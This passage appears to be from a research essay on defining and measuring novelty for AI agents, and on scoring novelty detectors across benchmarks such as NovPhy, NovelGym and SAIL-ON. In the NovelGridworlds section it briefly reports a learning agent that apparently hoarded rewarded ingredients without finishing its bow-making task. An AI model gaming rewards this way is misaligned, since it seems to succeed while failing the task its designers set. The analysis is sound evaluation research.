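The method works out which objects a bird can reach, which other objects each hit would move, and whether the movement would reveal the change. For example, lower friction shows when a stone block slides but not when it falls from above. The method produces two scores between 0 and 1. The first is based on the share of reachable targets that would not reveal the change, and the second on how many shots a player would waste by always aiming at the target whose fall would disturb the most relevant objects.

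Suppose a level has three birds and five reachable targets, and hitting either of two targets would reveal the change. Three fifths of the targets reveal nothing, and dividing that fraction by the number of birds gives a first score of 0.2. If the best target is one of the two revealing ones, no shots are wasted and the second score is 0. Pinto and colleagues average the two scores, so the difficulty is 0.1. If no available shot would reveal the change, both scores are 1.

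No suitable AI agents were publicly available, so the researchers tested the method on 20 people. The players first practised on ten normal levels, then had one attempt at each of 15 levels in which pigs fell more slowly, wood was bouncier or stone was harder to destroy. Players noticed each change most often in the levels rated easy and least often in those rated hard. Everyone noticed the slower-falling pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones.

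The number of shots fitted the predictions less well. With the tougher stone, players needed fewer shots in the medium levels than in the easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players noticed the change early but took extra shots to make sure.

This is better evidence of prediction than the solution-space study provides, although it covers only three changes and three broad grades of difficulty. The method also can't calculate where a falling object will land, and it treats a doubled mass the same as a tripled one.

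Pinto and colleagues call their measure agent-independent because they collected no data from agents to build it. But it still relies on a reference agent, an ideal player who knows exactly how normal objects move and recognises any departure from this. The measure is useful for judging an agent's failure to report novelty. If a changed block looks normal and no shot can move it, the failure is not evidence against the agent.

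### Editing the agent's model

Alspector, who also worked on the 2021 framework, proposed in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) to measure novelty by how much of an agent's knowledge would have to change. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so Alspector suggests approximating it with compression, the technique used to make zip files.

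The method compares two compressed, near-optimal models of the task, one from before the change and one from after. *Representation Edit Distance* (RED) is the amount of editing needed to turn the first into the second, divided by the length of the second. If the new model is 1,000 bits long and 200 of those bits are additions to the old one, RED is 0.2.

Alspector suggests that the difference between the two lengths may measure the amount of editing. This works for additions but not for replacements. If an agent has to replace its rule that the yellow key opens the door with an equally long rule about the blue key, the difference is zero, yet an agent that keeps the old rule can't open the door.

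RED also depends on the task, so the same change can be a small novelty for one task and a large one for another. Alspector's example is the coronavirus. Knowing that it was an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and hand-washing, so the existing model needed little editing. Developing a vaccine required a molecular model of the virus, which meant much more editing.

Alspector ran no experiments and wrote that the framework's predictions still needed testing. So there are no data on how well RED matches the difficulty agents experience.

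### Later attempts

In a 2023 paper, Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity that exists without any agent, such as the number of objects, from complexity that depends on the agent's skills and goals. They argue that a measure based on only one of these would be skewed. For instance, a boulder in a maze adds an object but can make the maze easier by blocking a wrong turning. A follow-up, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), still aims for measures that could predict how difficult an agent will find a new environment. In 2025, Holder and colleagues, who include a contributor to the first paper, concluded from SAIL-ON that there was no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depended heavily on the agent.

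More recent work concerns the difficulty of tasks in general. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied 5,230 tasks for AI agents, in areas such as programming and web browsing. They first estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents, using a model from educational testing:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A language model's uncertainty as it read another model's reasoning about a task was one of the more useful clues for predicting the task's difficulty before any agent attempted it.

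The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.399 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, but only 0.225 for a benchmark it had never seen. In a related test, the predictor picked the harder of two tasks from an unseen benchmark about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A novel task is likely to resemble an unseen benchmark more than a familiar one, so novelty makes difficulty harder to predict.

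But even a weak prediction can make a failure more informative. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated one programming task as about average in difficulty, yet agents succeeded on only 9 per cent of attempts. An OpenAI audit had already found that the task's instructions left out necessary information. Agents did better than predicted on another task, which the audit had discussed as an example of contamination, where a model may have seen the answer in training. Two cases don't prove much, but predicted difficulty could not differ from the results in this way if "difficult" just meant "failed".

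*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) separates the difficulty of an environment from the weakness of an agent. It estimates difficulty from probabilities under a reference distribution meant to represent broad knowledge of the world. An agent's weakness is the environment's difficulty for that agent minus the environment's own difficulty. In effect, the distribution serves as the reference agent, as the 497 agents do for Krsteski and Meyer.

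### Circular or merely relative

A harm-based definition of novelty is circular when it is used to explain the failure that defines it. For example, "the classifier was wrong because the input was out of model scope" only repeats that the classifier was wrong. But Guérin and colleagues use the term only to specify what monitors should detect, and the definition is sound for that purpose.

Farid and colleagues' definition is circular in a more limited way. Being out of distribution can't explain a rise in the robot's expected cost, because that rise is what the term means. But it can help explain a single crash, because an expected cost describes what tends to happen over many runs. Similarly, "the glass broke because it was fragile" is informative because it attributes the break to a lasting tendency of the glass rather than to an unusually hard blow.

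When novelty is defined by a change's effect on a separate reference agent's performance, the definition is relative rather than circular. Poisonousness is also relative, since chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are safe for people. Calling chocolate poisonous to dogs is different from saying that a particular dog has died from it, because a vet can learn from other dogs what chocolate will probably do to this one, and the prediction can be wrong. Similarly, anyone with a standard delivery robot can check the claim that a floor is novel for that kind of robot, and the claim can still be true if a better robot crosses the floor.

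Dissimilarity-based definitions are also relative, because they depend on an agent's past experience and on a chosen score. With either kind of definition, researchers can address this by stating what a claim of novelty is relative to. For a harm-based definition, this means naming the reference agent, its state of training and the task. Two laboratories that choose different reference agents may then disagree about whether a floor is novel, but each can check the other's result.

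## How should tests score changes that do no harm?

People who design tests for novelty detectors can include only changes they already know are harmful. Or they can choose changes by a rule that ignores harm, such as taking one of each type on a list, and then measure the effect of each change.

Suppose a laboratory makes ten changes to the delivery robot's building. Four each add five minutes to a delivery and six add nothing. Testing only the four harmful changes saves the time spent on harmless ones, such as green walls. But the average delay in this test is five minutes, compared with two minutes for all ten changes, so novelty looks more harmful than it is. The test also can't show whether a detector raises needless alarms, because it includes no harmless changes.

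When an independent rule selects the changes, the test results show which ones do harm. The average delay still depends on the list, since adding 90 harmless paint colours would cut it to 0.2 minutes. The agents' designers should also have no influence on the list. *Generating novelty in open-world multi-agent strategic board games* describes a Monopoly simulator kept separate from agent development for this reason.

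### Tests in which the change has to matter

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *NovPhy*. Their test, built on a copy of Angry Birds, applies eight changes to five kinds of physical task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. The change affects every solution to a task. They compare this to bowling on a lane that has become slippery, where the ball must still roll along the lane to reach the pins. They also pair each changed task with a normal one that needs a different solution, so an agent can't succeed by repeating what worked before.

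Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection "trivial", because an agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. They suggest that detection could be tested properly with separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change, but they left these out because they were mainly interested in adaptation. As a result, their test can't distinguish an agent that detects the change itself from one that only detects its own failure.

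Even this kind of detection was difficult for the agents, which looked for shifts in their own pass rates. The best of them correctly detected the change in about 45 per cent of trials, compared with 96 per cent for human players. An agent that always shoots straight at the pigs managed about 15 per cent, because its results usually changed little.

The pairing also makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. To create the normal tasks, Gamage and colleagues removed the change and then adjusted the layout until the task could be solved without it. An agent therefore faces a new layout along with the change. In one case the change is only a new colour, which doesn't affect how objects move, so the need for a different solution must come from the layout. One agent that did no further learning passed 66 per cent of these recoloured tasks and 6 per cent of the tasks with a new fan that blew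 objects off course. Trials with the new layout and the old colour would show how many of the failures were due to colour.

Some changes that were designed to matter made little difference to people. When a current of air became stronger, players in the simplest tasks only had to aim slightly differently. They failed to notice this change more often than any other, and those who didn't notice it did about as well as those who did.

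### When labels and results disagree

Other designers label changes as harmful, helpful or irrelevant in advance. *NovelGym* lists twelve changes to its pogo-stick task, of which it calls eight detrimental, one beneficial and three nuisances. It measures harm separately, as

novelty impact = success rate before the change − success rate just after it

The experiments compared two hybrid agents, which combine planning and learning as *RAPid-Learn* does, with two agents that rely on reinforcement learning throughout.

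| Change | Label | Impact on hybrid agents | Impact on learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be broken only with an axe | Detrimental | 0.69–0.83 | 1.00 |
| The agent must stand further from the trader | Detrimental | 0.45–0.50 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Fences surround the trees | Detrimental | 0.38–0.41 | 1.00 |
| The crafting table is on fire | Detrimental | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A chest contains all the ingredients | Beneficial | Not reported | 0.00–0.01 |

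All the agents succeeded 100 per cent of the time before the changes, so the impact could not fall below zero even if a change made the task much easier. A benefit could appear only in the time an agent took. The printed formula subtracts the time after a change from the time before it, but the results treat lower values as better, so the subtraction was presumably the other way round. If so, the chest saved the learning agents about three steps.

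*NovelGym* omits the results for the hybrid agents because it says the chest "is not a novelty" for them. These agents respond only when a step fails, and the chest makes no step fail. But the paper defines novelty by what an agent has experienced or can work out from its knowledge, and the hybrid agents had never come across the chest. Leaving the cell blank also means readers can't tell whether the chest affected them.

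The experiments included none of the three nuisances, so those labels are untested. In one nuisance, traders are sometimes too busy to trade. The agent has to trade platinum for titanium to finish its task, so this change may well slow it down.

*NovelGridworlds*, an earlier test by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues from the same laboratory, shows how wrong such labels can be. It classifies changes by what is new (an object, an attribute or an action) and by whether the change is beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant to the task. In one task, an agent collects sticks and string to make a bow. A change labelled "beneficial" gives the agent two items instead of one whenever it breaks something. After this change, a learning agent's success rate fell from 92 to 29 per cent, even with about two million further steps of training.

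But the agent's total reward went up. It earned points for each ingredient as well as for the finished bow, and Goel and colleagues suggest that it may have hoarded ingredients without completing the task. Whether the change was harmful or helpful therefore depends on whether loss means failing to make the bow or missing out on reward.

They also tested a planning agent on three changes and measured how much each one altered the cost of its actions. Fences raised the cost by between 16 and 82 per cent, depending on the task. A "beneficial" axe that doubled the yield made almost no difference, partly because the agent sometimes didn't use it. An "irrelevant" arrow or spring changed the cost by between −3 and +11 per cent. The agent reported all three changes every time and got a perfect detection score, although under the taxonomy it should learn to ignore the arrow and the spring. The score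 is fair if "ignore" means "carry on with the task", but under a harm-based definition those reports would be false alarms.

### SAIL-ON's smart homes

The SAIL-ON programme took the second approach. Holder and colleagues applied its evaluation to software that uses household sensors to infer what someone is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days. A change began on a random day between the 30th and 50th and continued to the end. The changes covered the programme's eight types of novelty, with 90 trials for each type. The team that built the detector, OTACON, learned what the changes were only after the evaluation.

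OTACON estimates how unlikely each new sensor reading would have been in the old conditions and checks for a lasting shift in these estimates. It also monitors the software's answers and accuracy. It retrains the software only if it detects a change and accuracy has fallen.

The detection rate is the share of trials in which the first report comes after the change. The false positive rate is the share in which a report comes before it. A third measure is the number of days from the change to the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials. Performance is measured by

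novelty reaction performance = agent's accuracy after the change ÷ baseline's accuracy before it

where the baseline is similar software that never adapts. The table lists the changes in order of reaction performance over the first 20 days.

| Change | Reaction performance | Detection rate | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from a different inhabitant | 0.79 | 90% | 6.5 |
| Visitors in the home | 0.81 | 91% | 0.9 |
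| The inhabitant's routine from later months | 0.82 | 94% | 13.5 |
| Brief, false departures from home | 0.91 | 87% | 18.7 |
| Cold that sets off motion sensors at random | 0.98 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Daily activities speeded up | 1.03 | 22% | 48.2 |
| Extra sensors | 1.03 | 17% | 103.0 |
| Sensors switched off in one room | 1.04 | 17% | 95.2 |

OTACON mostly detected the changes that lowered accuracy and missed those that didn't. The detector in three-dimensional CartPole, by contrast, detected many changes that did little harm. The ratios just above 1 don't prove that accuracy improved, because OTACON's software was generally a little better than the baseline to begin with.

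The last row shows the advantage of measuring harm. Holder and colleagues expected switching off a room's sensors to reduce accuracy immediately, but it caused little or no loss. A test designer who included only changes that seemed certain to hurt performance would probably have included this one.

SAIL-ON's detection measures count any report after a change as correct, including a report of the extra sensors, and silence lowers the detection rate. Only an alarm before the change counts as a false positive. OTACON stayed silent in 83 per cent of the extra-sensor trials, which would be correct under a harm-based definition but might be a mistake under one based on regret. Holder and colleagues point out that retraining with the extra sensors could make the software more accurate, but OTACON misses this opportunity because it waits for accuracy to fall.

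A detector can also get credit by luck. Holder and colleagues compared OTACON with the Drift Detection Method, which looks for a rise in the software's errors. That method "correctly" detected the extra sensors in 19 per cent of trials, slightly more often than OTACON. But in 80 per cent of the trials it raised an alarm before anything changed, and in the rest its alarm came 48 days after the change on average. Many of these correct detections may have been late false alarms. Trials that run for 200 days without any change would show how many such detections to expect by chance.

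### Fixed strategies in altered games

If an agent adapts during a test, its later performance reflects both the harm from the change and the agent's recovery. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) avoided mixing the two in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* by using strategies that never change. They altered the rules or payoffs of two games and measured the results.

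One game was the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original version, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Thirty strategies played each other for 100 rounds per pair, with the original payoffs and with 20 altered sets. The other game was two-player poker, with ten strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pair. The rule changes included swapping the players' hands before the showdown and removing all cards below ten.

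The scores of the two players in a pair always add up to 1, as they do if each player's score is their share of the money. Kejriwal and colleagues use two measures:

robustness of a strategy to a change = its average score against all opponents after the change

global impact of a change = average of |score after − score before|, over all strategies and opponents

Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 did not change the scores. Changes that reversed the order of the payoffs generally had a large global impact. In poker, swapping hands had an impact of about 0.09, restricting betting had an impact of about 0.07, and the other three changes had less.

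Global impact measures how much the results change, not how much harm a change does. If one player's share falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the opponent's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the impact is 0.3 even though the opponent has gained. This is the average of the absolute changes. In a zero-sum game, the signed changes always average to zero, so a change can harm a particular strategy but can't harm the strategies on average.

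Relative scores can also hide losses that both players suffer. In one altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 60 points each if they make the same choice and 20,000 each if they make different choices. Two players who always cooperate each get 19,940 fewer points per round than they would if one of them defected. But because both players always get the same number of points, every strategy has a relative score of 0.5. Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that strategy no longer affects the payoff, although it still affects how many points the players get.

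The robustness formula doesn't subtract the score before the change. A strategy that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore looks more robust than one that stays at 0.5. The most robust poker player by this measure chose its actions at random. Kejriwal and colleagues explain that rule changes can't easily disrupt a player who follows no pattern. However, the random player was already strong. Before the changes, one of the more sophisticated strategies ended up with only 24 per cent of the money against it.

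The scores of Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, also varied little across the altered games. Because it copies, the number of times only it cooperates differs by at most one from the number of times only its opponent does. Its relative score therefore tends to stay near 0.5 whatever the payoffs are.

*PokerOWL* (2026) also introduces changes first and measures the harm afterwards, using a neural network that plays poker against seven opponents. About half of its 25 basic changes hurt the network's performance. The harm depended on the opponents. A ban on folding halved the network's money against random players and cut it to a third against cautious ones, but raised it by 20 per cent against players who never fold. A simple detector that reported a change whenever the money fell below its recent average gave a false alarm in the 11th or 12th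 tournament, before the ban started in the 21st.

### One set of reports, two rankings

In an invented example, four of the ten changes to the robot's building are harmful. Detector A reports all ten, and detector B reports only the four harmful ones.

| Scoring rule | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| One point for every change reported | 10 | 4 |
| One point for each harmful change reported, minus one for each harmless change reported | −2 | 4 |
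| One point for every change reported, in a test with only the four harmful changes | 4 | 4 |

A scores higher under the first rule and B under the second, although each detector's reports are the same under both rules. The last row shows that A and B get the same score when the test includes only harmful changes. A third detector that raises an alarm every day would also get 4 points, so its score on that test wouldn't distinguish it from A or B.

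If B misses one of the harmful changes, whether A or B scores higher depends on the size of the penalty. With the earlier figures of €100 for an engineer's visit and €2,000 for an early warning of harm, A is worth 4 × €2,000 − 10 × €100 = €7,000, and B is worth 3 × €2,000 − 3 × €100 = €5,700. If a visit costs €500, A is worth €3,000 and B is worth €4,500. A single official penalty would therefore give some users the wrong ranking.

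The smart-home results can also be scored both ways. Holder and colleagues tested another detector, IncKS, which compares the distribution of each feature of the sensor data with its past distribution. If every change should be reported, OTACON was right in 59 per cent of all trials and IncKS in 49 per cent. If the last three changes in the table count as harmless and silence about them is correct, the figures are 83 per cent and 38 per cent. OTACON's lead grows from 10 percentage points to 45 because IncKS raised an alarm at some point in every trial with those three changes.

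### What a test should report

This rescoring was possible because Holder and colleagues published separate detection rates for each type of change. With only an overall average, readers would have had to accept one definition of novelty. A test should also describe how its designers chose the changes and publish the states before and after each one, so that other researchers can apply their own measure of dissimilarity.

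The test should record when the detector raised an alarm in each trial, including trials where nothing changed. Alarms for harmless changes should have their own column, so that someone who defines novelty by dissimilarity can add them to the correct detections and someone who defines it by harm can count them as false alarms.

To measure harm, a test needs to record how a named reference agent performs before and after the change, with the agent's learning switched off. It should report raw figures as well as ratios, because a ratio can hide a better starting point and a relative score can hide a loss that all agents share. It should also report the uncertainty in each figure, so that a small sample doesn't make a harmful change look harmless. Difficulty scores calculated in advance can help designers choose a varied set of changes, but they predicted the harm from individual changes too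 poorly to replace measuring it.

To measure regret, testers also need to estimate the best performance achievable after the change. Without that estimate, the new door in the robot's building and the extra sensors in the smart home will look harmless in the results, and nobody will be able to tell how much the agents could have gained from them.
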